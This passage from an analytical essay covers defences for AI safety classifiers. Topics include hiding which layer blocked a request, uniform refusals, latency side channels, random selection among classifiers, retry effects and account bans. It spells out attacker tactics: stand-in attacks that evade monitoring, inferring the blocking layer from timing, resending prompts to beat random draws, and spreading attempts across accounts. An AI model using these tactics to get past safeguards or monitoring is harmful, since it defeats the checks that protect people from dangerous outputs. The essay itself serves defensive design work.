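These results don't show that hiding the layer prevents 38 successful attacks in 100, because the two attacks used different training data and searched for different lengths of time. The first attack cost about $1,000 in computing and the second about $30, so a bigger budget might have raised the second attack's 33% success rate. But the researchers saved time by checking their stand-in attacks against each of the target's layers separately. An attacker who saw only final results would have needed more attempts, because they would have had to test combinations against the whole system. To measure the effect of hiding the layer fairly, researchers would need to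 run the same attack twice with the same budget, changing only whether the layer was visible.

Other features of the experiment make both figures hard to apply to a commercial service. The researchers favoured the defender by letting the stack refuse 15% of harmless requests. That is far more than most services could accept, although the test set included many requests that models often refuse by mistake. But the researchers used fairly small models, and a large developer can probably train better classifiers.

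Hiding the layer may also push attackers towards methods that are harder to notice. The settings in the paper imply that one run of the first attack needed roughly 260,000 decisions from the input classifier alone. The stand-in attack sent the target only 40 messages per harmful question, and McKenzie and colleagues thought monitoring would be less likely to catch it. A developer who hides the layer still has to worry about attackers who do most of their work on a stand-in.

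### Scores

Hiding a classifier's score slows an attacker's search but is far from a complete defence, since one attack that used only the yes-or-no decisions still succeeded 71% of the time.

Application developers lose some flexibility without scores. A company that runs a service for children might want a stricter threshold than one that sells software to toxicologists. The model developer can meet much of this need by offering a few fixed settings. Blocked users would gain little from seeing a number, so model developers can usually keep scores private.

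### Uniform refusals on a live service

McKenzie and colleagues suggest making all refusals look alike. For instance, when a classifier flags a request, the system can have the main model write the refusal, so that it resembles the refusals the model gives on its own.

This would make it harder for honest users to know what to do next. If the model has misunderstood a request, rephrasing it may be enough. If a classifier has blocked a whole kind of work, a security researcher may need to apply for special access. Application developers also need to know whether the model or a classifier refused. Anthropic can automatically retry a refused request on another model, but only when a classifier blocked it. Software that handles its own retries also has to recognise the block.

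A developer could reduce the conflict by giving the reason for a block without identifying the layer that blocked the request. With the label "bio", a user can see which rule is involved. Users benefit much less from knowing whether the input or output classifier triggered the block, and attackers want that information. The main model could attach the same label when it refuses for the same reason, and the automatic retry could then cover both cases.

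Even if every layer returns the same refusal message, an attacker may be able to tell from the response time which layer refused. If the input classifier takes 0.2 seconds and a full answer takes 8, a refusal that arrives almost immediately must have come from the input classifier. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend running every stage even after an earlier one has flagged the request.

Finishing the answers to blocked requests may cost little for ordinary traffic. If the input classifier flags 0.1% of requests, and those are about as long as the others, the main model's computing costs would rise by about 0.1%. During an attack, though, the developer would pay to generate answers it had already decided to withhold. Some of those answers would be harmful, so the software would have to discard them reliably. An error like the one that let flagged text through to Sharma and colleagues'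 testers would be more dangerous if the system routinely completed blocked requests.

The layer is harder to hide when users can watch the answer appear and break off. The developer could hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, but at 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer would take ten seconds to appear. Every honest user would have to wait, including the great majority whose requests are never blocked. Delaying only suspicious answers would avoid most of this waiting, but attackers could then infer from the delay that they had attracted attention.

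It isn't clear whether showing answers as they are generated helps or hurts security overall. It can reveal the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it. But McKenzie and colleagues said that their stand-in attack would not have worked against a classifier that checks the answer as it appears. For most chat products, I doubt that hiding the output classifier's decision would justify making users wait for the full answer.

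### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic discloses much of what McKenzie and colleagues advised developers to hide. An API refusal usually includes a short explanation as well as the policy area. The block can come before any output or partway through, and this timing is a clue to which layer of safeguards blocked the request. If another model takes over, the response names that model and marks where the switch happened.

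Anthropic's guides differ on how the model's own refusals appear. The guide to streaming refusals lists them as ordinary text, while a billing guide gives them the same "refusal" label as classifier blocks. The billing guide adds that the category field identifies the classifier responsible, so programmers can tell the model's refusals from classifier blocks whichever guide is right.

Because users can see when they are switched to a weaker model, Anthropic can offer that model's answer without misleading anyone, and a mistaken block inconveniences the user less than an outright refusal would. Interconnects quoted an early Anthropic figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch, so users might want an explanation in up to one session in twenty.

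Anthropic gives users of its apps a fairly specific explanation of how certain requests are handled. The help page for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 lists virology, toxicology and molecular design as areas where a request to Opus 5.5 may go to Opus 5 instead. Requests about penetration testing, in which someone tries to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses, may go to the older Opus 4.8. Requests for the model's internal reasoning get no substitute answer. The page also advises that editing an earlier message before trying again often helps. This is good advice for someone whose harmless question triggered a classifier, but an attacker would do the same thing.

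OpenAI gives less precise feedback in some cases. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* doesn't specify how much suspicious activity will lead to a customer losing access to a model. The error code for lost access identifies the cybersecurity policy, but because the decision depends on a pattern of activity, an attacker may not know which message caused it.

An honest customer may not know what caused a restriction, which is worse than a single refused request because it can last seven days unless the customer gets support to lift it sooner. OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. Those customers can get an error for a particular request, which makes the cause easier to find.

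OpenAI also had trouble with notices about switching. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it sent some suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* said that request logs would show which model had answered. At first, only a test version of the command-line program displayed a notice, though OpenAI expected to add others within days. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that false triggers were locking people out. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but a developer can avoid this kind of confusion by finishing the notices before it starts rerouting traffic.

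OpenAI describes the protections for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, in general terms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions refusal training, classifiers and later detection of misuse, and says that the previous generation added classifiers that read the model's internal activity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that classifiers make jailbreaks much harder, but its jailbreak tests don't show how much harder, because they cover the main model without its production safeguards. Outsiders can therefore learn what kinds of protection exist but can't judge how well they work together.

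Astra also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. *Path to Astra* doesn't mention telling users when this applies to them. Keeping the status secret could mislead an attacker, since a jailbreak that fails on a flagged account might work on another, and the attacker wouldn't know which result to trust. But a security researcher whom OpenAI flagged by mistake would just find the model less helpful and have no obvious reason to appeal.

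Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by treating verified users differently. Anthropic has programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences organisations, and OpenAI offers trusted access for cybersecurity work. These programmes mainly give approved users more access, but a developer could also use them to explain blocks in more detail than it would want to show everyone. People who can't or don't want to verify their identity would still get vaguer explanations. OpenAI acknowledged in early 2026 that trusted access wouldn't suit everyone and said it planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. That would make mistaken blocks less disruptive but also give attackers clearer feedback about each attempt.

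## Deciding whether to randomize among classifiers

Unlike secrecy, choosing a classifier at random can help even against an attacker who has a copy of every classifier and knows the odds of each being chosen, because the system chooses after the attacker has settled on a message. Similarly, football goalkeepers vary the side they dive to on penalty kicks, because a goalkeeper who always dived left would concede every shot to the right. A kicker who knows that goalkeepers do this still has to guess which side they will choose.

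Choosing a classifier at random is worthwhile only if it works better than both using the best classifier every time and running all the classifiers on every request. Most of the theory makes the first comparison.

### The game between defender and attacker

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) describes the contest over a classifier as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker then changes each input, within some limit, to cause as many mistakes as possible. The score is the adversarial risk, which is the chance that the classifier makes a mistake under this attack.

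Pinot and colleagues proved that no fixed pair of choices is stable in this game. Whatever classifier the defender picks, the attacker has a best attack on it, and the defender could then do better by switching to a classifier that resists that attack. Training on adversarial examples runs into this problem, because the new classifier has a different best attack from the one used in training. The result also limits the attacker, since an attack that has to work on any classifier is never as good as one tailored to a particular classifier. A defender therefore gains something by making tailoring harder.

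They then proved that choosing randomly between classifiers can beat any single classifier. For any classifier A, if B is the classifier that does best against the optimal attack on A, a system that usually uses A and sometimes uses B has a lower adversarial risk than A alone. B has its own weaknesses, so more attacks are possible, but many of them work only when the system draws the vulnerable classifier. In one of their illustrations, an attacker can succeed on eight inputs against the original classifier and on seven after retraining. With an even draw, two of the original eight attacks always work, the other six work half the time, and three new ones also work half the time, for an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 successes.

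The proof assumes only two labels, which suits a classifier that separates harmful from harmless. It also assumes that the attacker does not randomize and incurs a small penalty for making changes. The penalty represents a limited number of queries or the risk of detection. The defender also has to find the best reply to the best attack, which is hard to calculate for a real classifier. Even then, the theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, so it could be tiny.

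Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, dropped the penalty and let the attacker randomize too. Their simplest example can be restated with requests placed on a line. Harmful requests make up half the traffic and sit at 0. Half of the harmless ones sit at −1 and half at +1. The attacker can move any request by up to 1. Classifier A allows only requests near −1, and classifier B allows only those near +1. If the system always uses A, the attacker gets every harmful request through by moving it to −1. If the system picks A or B with equal probability, the attacker has to move each harmful request left or right before the pick, so on average half of them fail. The attacker also tries to get harmless requests flagged, and in either case always succeeds by moving them to 0. The total risk therefore falls from 100% to 75%.

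If the attacker always moved left, the defender could stop the attack by using B. If the attacker also flips a coin, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy. Game theorists call this a mixed Nash equilibrium, and Meunier and colleagues proved that the general game always has at least an approximate one. The lowest risk a defender can reach by randomizing therefore equals the highest risk an attacker can force without seeing the defence first. Perfect randomization would remove the advantage of knowing the defence, but it wouldn't stop attacks that succeed without that knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's randomized detector had the same limit.

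Meunier and colleagues tested randomization on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It improved accuracy under attack by only a little more than one percentage point over a single classifier. Training took about four times as long with two classifiers and twelve times as long with four. Meunier and colleagues said the experiments took too much computation to support precise conclusions.

### How the first defence of this kind failed

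Pinot and colleagues had reported a much larger gain. They trained one classifier, A, on adversarial examples, then gave a second, B, ordinary training on images altered to fool A. The system chose between them at random, picking A most of the time. On CIFAR-10, it classified 55% of images correctly under attack, compared with 42% for A alone. The attack was adaptive. It used both classifiers and the probability of choosing each, and calculated the average over the random choice exactly.

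*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this averaging was the flaw in the test, because the attack in effect targets an average classifier that the system never uses. Suppose an attacker can take ten steps in any direction, and that ten steps north would fool A while ten steps east would fool B. The averaged attack heads northeast. After ten steps it has gone only about seven steps north and seven steps east, so it fools neither classifier, although going straight north or straight east would have fooled one of them.

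Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time. It looks for a change that fools A, then tries to adjust that change to fool B too, keeping each adjustment only if the system as a whole does no better against it. They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with several kinds of network. In one case, accuracy was 61.1% under the averaged attack and 40.7% under theirs, while A alone scored 45.7%. On ImageNet, the larger set of photographs, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 19.5%, compared with 24.3% for A alone. The randomized pair did worse than the single classifier in every combination of network and image set they tested. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) independently broke the defence.

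A simple check would have exposed the problem in the rebuilt system. An ordinary attack on A succeeded on 54.3% of images, and the system drew A about 90% of the time. An attacker who ignored B would therefore have succeeded at least 0.9 × 54.3 = 49% of the time, so the true accuracy was at most 51%. Testers of a randomized defence should try the best attack on each member separately before trusting a cleverer attack on the whole group.

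A designer who finds that attacks on one classifier rarely fool another has only weak evidence that their weaknesses differ, and still needs to know how often an attack aimed at both succeeds. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network resisted about 87% of the images built to fool another one, but an attacker who aimed at all three could often find an image that fooled most of them. The one-at-a-time attack reduced the accuracy of a random draw to 14.9%, which means that an image fooled about 2.5 of the three networks on average. The averaged attack left accuracy at 43.4%, which made the random draw look more robust than it was.

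### When a draw beats the better classifier

In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a draw between two classifiers helps. Their argument sorts the inputs by what the attacker can do with each one. Here is an invented example with harmful requests and two classifiers, A and B:

- On 4% of requests, a single version fools both classifiers. The attack works whichever one the system draws.
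- On 20%, the attacker can fool either classifier, but needs a different version for each. The attacker has to guess, and an even draw makes the guess right half the time.
- On 6%, the attacker can fool only A.
- On 2%, the attacker can fool only B.
- On the remaining 68%, no version fools either.

Used alone, A fails on 4 + 20 + 6 = 30% of harmful requests, and B fails on 4 + 20 + 2 = 26%. Picking one of the two at random with equal probability fails on all of the 4% and on half of the other vulnerable requests, or 4 + 10 + 3 + 1 = 18%.

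Let r1 and r2 be the two classifiers' adversarial risks, and let d be the share of inputs where the attacker can fool each classifier but no single version of the input fools both. An even draw between the classifiers then has a risk of (r1 + r2 − d)/2, which in the example is (30 + 26 − 20)/2 = 18%. The theorem also implies that an even draw beats the better classifier only if d is larger than the gap between r1 and r2. Here d is 20 points and the gap is 4, so the even draw has a lower risk than the better classifier, 18% compared with 26%.

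The condition compares the benefit of unpredictability with the harm from using a weaker classifier. Drawing B more often than A increases total failures, even though B is the better classifier. Suppose the system draws B 60% of the time instead of 50%. Failures on requests where only A is vulnerable would fall from 3% to 2.4%, and those where only B is vulnerable would rise from 1% to 1.2%. But on the large group of requests that need a different version to fool each classifier, the attacker would always send the version that fools B and would succeed 60% of the time. Failures there would rise from 10% to 12%, bringing the total from 18% to 19.6%. The total would keep rising as the system drew B more often, reaching 26% if it always used B.

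When the gap is larger than d, using the better classifier more often always helps, so the defender should use it every time. With two classifiers, the defender therefore only needs to consider an even draw and the better classifier alone, because at least one of these does as well as any uneven odds. Pinot and colleagues' method produced a strong classifier A and a classifier B that an attacker could fool on every image. Its uneven odds looked best only because the attack used to choose them was too weak. Under the stronger attack, the best policy was to use A every time.

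The same two failure rates can lead to the opposite decision if the weaknesses overlap more. Suppose A and B still fail on 30% and 26% of requests, but a single version now gets past both on 21%, and only 3% need a different version for each classifier. The random draw then fails on (30 + 26 − 3)/2 = 26.5%, slightly more than B alone. A designer who knows only each classifier's failure rate can't tell these two cases apart.

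### Limits on the gain

Even in the best case, choosing between two classifiers at random can't reduce the risk below half that of the worse one. In the example, this floor is 15%, and the risk would fall that far only if, for every request on which B is vulnerable, an attacker needed a different version to get past A. If one classifier's risk is more than twice the other's, using the better one alone is always safer, however different their weaknesses are. Adding a cheap, weak classifier to a strong one for variety therefore won't help if the system has to choose between them.

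For larger groups, Dbouk and Shanbhag rank the classifiers from lowest to highest risk, divide each risk by its rank and take the smallest result. No random draw among the classifiers can have a risk below this floor. With risks of 26%, 30% and 36%, the results are 26%, 15% and 12%, so the floor is 12%. If the third classifier's risk were 60%, its result would be 20% and the floor would be 15%, the same as with the first two alone. Their rule of thumb is that a third classifier's risk should be at most one and a half times the second's, or 45% here.

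With three classifiers, the best arrangement is always one of these: one classifier alone, an even draw between two, an even draw among all three, or a draw that uses one classifier half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With more than three, the number of possibilities grows quickly, so Dbouk and Shanbhag developed a search procedure that repeatedly attacks the group and adjusts the odds of drawing each classifier. The result is only as reliable as the attack used in the search. For groups of any size, a random draw can never have a higher adversarial risk than its worst member, a guarantee that does not hold for an ensemble that averages its members' scores.

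Real image classifiers stay far above the floor, because attacks that work on one of them often work on the others. Dbouk and Shanbhag trained one small network that failed on 58.0% of CIFAR-10 images under attack. A draw between two networks failed on 55.6%. If the two were equally strong, the formula implies that d was only about 5% of images. A draw among five networks failed on 52.7%, whereas five equally strong networks with ideal differences could have failed on only about 12%.

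For jailbreaks, d may be smaller still. The theorem applies to text as well as images, since it assumes nothing about the type of classifier and very little about what changes the attacker can make. But attackers have more freedom with text, so if one wording gets past A and another gets past B, there is a good chance that a third gets past both. The 20% in the example is therefore probably generous to the defender. There seems to be no published measurement of d for a pair of AI safeguards, so a developer would have to measure it on its own classifiers.

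### A draw compared with running both

A system that runs both A and B on every request and blocks the request if either flags it fails only when a single version gets past both. In the example, its failure rate is 4%, compared with 18% when one classifier is drawn at random. The table again assumes that each classifier flags a different 0.1% of harmless requests.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests flagged | Classifiers run per request |
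|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 30% | 0.1% | 1 |
| B alone | 26% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Even draw between A and B | 18% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Run both, block if either flags | 4% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Run both, block only if both flag | 32% | 0% | 2 |

These figures allow one attempt per request, and retries would make the draw look worse.

This is consistent with Pinot and colleagues' theorem that a random draw can beat any single classifier. A rule that runs both classifiers and blocks a request if either flags it counts as a single classifier in their sense, so some draw can beat it, but that draw would have to include the combined rule and some further classifier. Their attacker also tries to cause both false positives and false negatives, whereas someone using a jailbreak only wants harmful requests to pass. The only downside of a stricter rule for the defender is therefore ordinary false positives.

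Choosing a classifier at random is worth considering only when running all of them would take too much computing or flag too many harmless requests. In Meunier and colleagues' example, classifier A allows only requests on the left and classifier B allows only those on the right, so running both would block every harmless request along with every harmful one.

The developer can usually reduce this problem by adjusting thresholds. If A and B each flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 0.1%, running both would flag 0.1%, the same as the draw. The looser thresholds would let more attacks through, but running both would still stop more attacks than the draw as long as a single version fooled both classifiers on fewer than 18% of harmful requests. The two classifiers will probably also share some false positives, so running both would flag fewer harmless requests than the table suggests.

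The compute needed depends on how large the classifiers are compared with the main model. Suppose generating an answer takes 100 units of compute. If each classifier takes 10, running both instead of one raises the total from 110 to 120, or about 9%, which seems a small increase for cutting failures from 18% to 4%. If each takes 50, the total rises from 150 to 200, and a developer with a lot of traffic might not be able to afford it. Anthropic saves compute in another way, by putting a check that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. A developer should compare this arrangement with picking one classifier at random before choosing.

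Dbouk and Shanbhag made the best case so far for the computing savings. Their training method, BARRE, starts with one classifier trained on adversarial examples. Each new classifier begins as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks aimed at the whole group, including itself. This is meant to keep it from sharing all the old weaknesses or becoming an easy target. The method also updates the probability of choosing each classifier as it goes.

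With four medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE's accuracy under attack was 52.13%. An ensemble that runs every network and averages the scores, trained with a leading method, reached 52.15%. BARRE needed 1.1 billion operations per image, while the averaging ensemble needed 4.4 billion. Across ensembles of two to four networks, BARRE saved between half and three quarters of the computing, and in most cases its accuracy was within about half a percentage point of the averaging ensemble's.

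The developer still has to train all the networks and keep them in memory, which limits how much this saves. The averaging ensemble classified 85.1% of unaltered images correctly and BARRE 83.5%, and for a safeguard such a difference could mean more false positives. Most of BARRE's benefit came from having several networks. One network alone scored 48.7%, and choosing at random among four that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained separately, without trying to make them differ, scored 51.4%.

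The comparison also leaves out the main alternative for a safeguard, which is to block a request if any classifier would block it. An ensemble that averages scores can allow a request that one member would have blocked, so a random draw that matches the averaging ensemble may not match this alternative. BARRE's results support drawing one classifier at random if a developer can afford to run only one per request and the classifiers are about equally strong.

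### Identical requests with different outcomes

Suppose two pharmacists ask the same question about a toxic dose, and classifier A flags the question while classifier B does not. If the system chooses between the classifiers at random, one pharmacist may get an answer and the other a refusal, for no reason either could discover. People generally expect a rule to treat identical cases alike, and a refusal that depends on chance is hard to explain or appeal.

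In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) studied randomization for decisions with higher stakes for each person, such as loans and university admissions. Applicants know how the decision is made and can, with some effort or expense, change how they present themselves to get a better result. Geary and Gouk proposed choosing a classifier at random for each decision, using odds that the institution publishes. They showed that with the best odds, this is never less accurate than using the best single classifier. It is strictly more accurate if the best single classifier still makes mistakes and there are two equally good classifiers that applicants would respond to differently when trying to game them.

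A bank might be able to judge applicants about equally well from their income records or their spending. If it chooses between the two at random, an applicant who has disguised only one can't count on getting the loan. Disguising both is harder, so some people will stop trying. Two safeguards used this way should likewise be similar in strength and require different attacks.

Geary and Gouk think randomizing could be fairer, because a system that rewards gaming puts honest applicants at a disadvantage, especially those who can't afford to game it. But they don't address the objection that two identical applicants could get different answers. They acknowledge that existing regulations may restrict randomized decisions in some areas, and suggest that those rules may need rethinking.

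The complaint is weaker for a chatbot than for a loan, because a mistaken refusal usually does much less harm and the user can try again. A draw also spreads mistakes more evenly. With A alone, the 0.1% of harmless requests that A wrongly flags are blocked every time, which could make the product useless to a toxicologist whose ordinary questions A flags. With an even draw, 0.2% of harmless requests are at risk, but each gets through half the time. The total number of mistaken blocks is the same, and nobody is shut out completely. However, companies that build on the model may find the inconsistency worse than a steady refusal, since software that passed every test could fail at random for a customer.

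One response is to fix the randomness in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this for classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, partly because the same input should always get the same label when a decision is critical. The method draws a set of random values once and uses them for every input. With enough values, the fixed classifier performs nearly as well under attack as the random one, and the number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

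A developer could do something similar with a group of classifiers by using a secret key to assign each exact wording to one of them. The two pharmacists would then get the same result if they typed the same words. But an attacker could get a new assignment by adding a comma, while an honest user who was refused would be refused again if they sent the same question unchanged. For most services it is probably better to choose the classifier at random and record which one judged each request, so that support staff can reproduce a mistaken block and correct the classifier that caused it.

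## Limiting repeated attempts

The even draw's 18% failure rate assumed one attempt per harmful request, but on most services anyone can send a refused message again.

### The Nag Factor

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls the advantage of repeated attempts against a random defence the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. If a random defence stops a particular attack with probability p on each independent try, it stops N tries in a row with probability p^N. If p is 0.99, the chance of stopping 100 tries in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A deterministic defence responds to the same message the same way each time, so resending it achieves nothing.

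On the first try, the random and fixed defences do equally well on average, because the developer can pick the fixed values at random. The random defence then falls further behind the fixed one with each repeated try, unless the attack always fails or always succeeds. The attacker can repeat the same attack without understanding the defence, and only has to notice when an attempt gets through.

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing, the voting method described earlier. They compared the usual version, which adds fresh noise every time, with one that reuses the same noise. Their attacker resubmitted photographs from CIFAR-10 and waited for a mistake. Accuracy stayed level with reused noise but fell with fresh noise as the number of tries grew, even with 100 noisy copies per vote, the number that the method's designers used.

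### Where fixing the randomness costs something

A designer might accept the Nag Factor if randomness made each single attempt much harder. To find out whether it does, Lucas and colleagues attacked random and fixed versions of three CIFAR-10 defences, with full knowledge of each:

- **Randomized smoothing** was equally robust in both versions once the vote included about five copies. The protection seems to come from the voting.
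- **An energy-based defence**, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts the image towards what a model rates as typical, gave nearly identical results in both versions.
- **DiffPure**, a diffusion defence, adds noise and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, along with any changes the attacker made. It classified 88% of images correctly under attack when the noise was random and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. With two alternating patterns it scored 83%, and with three it matched the random version.

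Fixing the noise therefore reduced the diffusion defence's robustness by 21 percentage points. Lucas and colleagues stress that about three quarters of the robustness survived, and they credit the noise-removal step for most of it. But when Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later gave the attacker the exact random values as well as the model, in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, diffusion defences lost most of their robustness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 16.8% accuracy in this kind of test. The original 88% was also too high, since Liu and colleagues reduced DiffPure to about 56% with an attack that averaged over ten random draws at each step. Unpredictability therefore probably provides much of this defence's protection on a first attempt.

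Fixing the noise also removes the mathematical guarantee of randomized smoothing. The proof relies on fresh noise, and an attacker who knows the fixed patterns can design an attack against them. In the experiments, however, knowing the patterns made almost no difference with five or more copies.

The alternating patterns may be a compromise. A defence that cycles through three patterns can give at most three different responses to the same input, so the fourth attempt repeats the first. A small group of classifiers has a similar limit, because an attacker gains nothing by resending a message that every classifier has already judged.

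### Retries against two classifiers

In the earlier two-classifier example, a single wording passes both classifiers for 4% of harmful requests. For another 28%, the attacker has a wording that passes only one, so each try has an even chance of getting through. After N tries, the share of harmful requests that get through is 4 + 28 × (1 − 0.5^N) percent.

That gives a failure rate of 18% after one try, 25% after two and 28.5% after three, approaching 32% with further tries. The random draw is worse than B alone (26%) from the third try and worse than A alone (30%) from the fourth, when its rate reaches 30.25%. With unlimited retries, the attacker can eventually exploit the weaknesses of both classifiers. A system that runs both and blocks a request if either flags it still fails on 4%, however often the attacker tries.

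A designer has to apply this calculation to each request separately. The draw stops 82% of harmful requests on average, and using that average in the formula would predict that 1 − 0.82^3, or 45%, get through within three tries. The true figure is 28.5%, because 68% of the requests never get through. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a related effect in language models that make many attempts at the same problems. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any single problem, but the average over a mixture of easy and very hard problems falls much more slowly. A tester should therefore send each attack many times and record the results for each request, because the success rate from single attempts is a poor predictor of the result after a hundred.

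### Repeating a probe to see through the randomness

Retries also help an attacker who is still learning how a defence behaves. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested this on five datasets, including data on phishing websites and on mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. Their defender trained 50 simple classifiers, each on a random half of the features, and accepted an input with a probability equal to the share of them that voted to accept it.

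Randomness in the defender lowered the success rate of a naive prober, who took every response at face value, by an average of 22.9%. A second prober sent each test input five times and trusted an acceptance only if all five responses agreed. This recovered 16.7%, leaving results that differed by only 5.1% from those against the same kind of ensemble with an ordinary majority vote. The randomness mainly multiplied the number of probes by five, which matters only if the service limits probes or makes them costly.

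The prober in this experiment wanted any input the system would accept. Sethi and colleagues cite an earlier game-theoretic result that a defender does best to choose classifiers with equal probability against an attacker with a particular target, but should not randomize against an attacker who will accept any success. Someone looking for a jailbreak falls between these cases, because they have a specific question but can word it almost any way they like.

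### Bans and extra accounts

If the developer bans an account at its first flag, an attacker with one account and one harmful question gets one try, and the draw's failure rate stays at 18%. But a second account raises the rate to 25% and a third to 28.5%, exactly as retries did.

Such a strict rule would also ban most honest users. Suppose a customer sends 20 harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random. After 100 days, the chance that the customer has been banned is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Banning at the third flag would ban fewer honest users, but it would give the attacker three tries per account, which already makes the draw worse than B alone.

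Counting flags over a short period works better. With the same classifier, about one in a million such customers would collect three false flags on any given day. In practice, however, false positives cluster, and a toxicologist could collect three in a morning. An attacker who knows the rule can stop at two flags a day, but this slows a long search considerably.

Instead of banning a flagged account, a developer can run both classifiers on it for the next few days. In the example, this keeps the attacker's success rate with a single account at 18%, as an immediate ban would, because no wording of the requests that failed the first time passes both classifiers. An honest user who is flagged keeps the service but temporarily faces a false positive rate of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Little extra computing is needed because few accounts are checked by both classifiers at once. An attacker can still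 get a new random choice of classifier by opening another account.

Bans probably work better against a person acting alone than against an organised group, which can get many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in a campaign to copy the abilities of its models.

### Drawing per request, per account or per period

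A developer can also limit retries by randomizing less often. The system could permanently assign each account to classifier A or B, or pick one classifier for all users each day. An honest user who repeats a question would then get a consistent response, at least for that day.

| Arrangement | First try | Second try, same account and day | With unlimited tries, accounts and time |
|---|---|---|---|
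| Draw per request | 18% | 25% | 32% |
| Draw per account | 18% | 28% | 32% |
| Draw per day | 18% | 28% | 32% |
| B alone | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Run both, block if either flags | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Drawing the classifier less often gives weaker protection on the second try because the attacker can learn from a block which classifier is in use. If a wording meant for A fails, the account must be on B, and the attacker can send the wording meant for B. The attacker's success rate with one account can then rise no higher than 28%, the average of the two classifiers' failure rates.

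Drawing a classifier at random for each account has a more serious weakness. An attacker needs to open three accounts, on average, to have one on each classifier. The attacker can then send each question through the account where it will pass, without causing another flag, so bans no longer help. If the classifier is drawn for each request instead, every use of a jailbreak that beats only one classifier risks being flagged.

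Permanent assignment is more useful against attacks that people share. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, studied a seller who gives every customer a slightly different copy of an image classifier. An attacker develops an adversarial image on one copy and tries it on another customer's, as a person might test an altered road sign on their own car before using it against another. On traffic-sign images, one type of attack transferred 6.5% of the time between separately trained copies, and 0.5% of the time between copies with deliberately altered parameters. The protection weakened gradually when several customers combined their copies.

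Giving chatbot accounts different versions of a safety classifier could stop a jailbreak posted online from working for everyone who tries it. It would not stop the person who created the jailbreak, because they are attacking their own version. With only two versions, the posted jailbreak would still work for about half of the accounts. Zhang and colleagues could produce many versions easily by changing parameters directly, but a chatbot developer would have to check whether such changes leave a safety classifier accurate enough.

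If the developer draws a classifier at random each day, an attacker can't reach the other classifier by opening extra accounts, but can wait for it. Anything one person learns about the day's classifier is also useful to everyone else that day. For a developer who has decided to randomize, drawing a classifier for each request, with a limit on flags, is usually better.

### What makes random checks work elsewhere

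Random patrols and inspections protect many things that nobody could guard all the time. Suppose a train ticket costs $3, the fine for travelling without one is $90, and inspectors check one passenger in twenty. Someone who never buys a ticket pays an average of $4.50 per trip in fines, so buying a ticket is cheaper. If the inspectors always checked the same trains, passengers could avoid those trains and travel free on the rest.

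Random ticket inspection works under four conditions. Inspectors are too few to check everyone, passengers can't tell when a check is coming, the fine is much larger than the fare, and a passenger can't escape the fine by boarding again under another name. In The Nag Factor, Lucas and colleagues assume nearly the opposite about penalties, describing a setting where querying a model is "cheap and not risky".

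An online service can easily make its checks unpredictable. Checking capacity is scarce in fewer cases, because a developer can often run a lightweight classifier on every request, but compute-heavy classifiers and human reviewers are limited. The conditions about penalties are the hardest to meet, because a blocked message delays the attacker by only a few seconds, and a banned attacker only has to get a new account.

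An attacker using the earlier jailbreak, which always passes A and never passes B, will be blocked about ten times while getting ten answers. If each block closes an account, the attacker loses about ten accounts, compared with none against A alone. This hardly matters if an account costs $1. If each account needs a verified identity that costs $100 to fake, the attacker pays about $1,000 and gives investigators about ten chances to find a connection.

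Randomness is therefore most promising for customers who would find their access hard to replace, such as organisations in the trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity and biology. A developer could randomly select some of their conversations for a slow, thorough check, and a customer who misused the access would risk losing it. Even there, deterrence may not be enough for the worst misuse. A railway can tolerate some fare evasion, but a developer may not be willing to give someone seeking help with a chemical weapon an 18% chance of getting it on the first try.

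### Monitoring across requests and accounts

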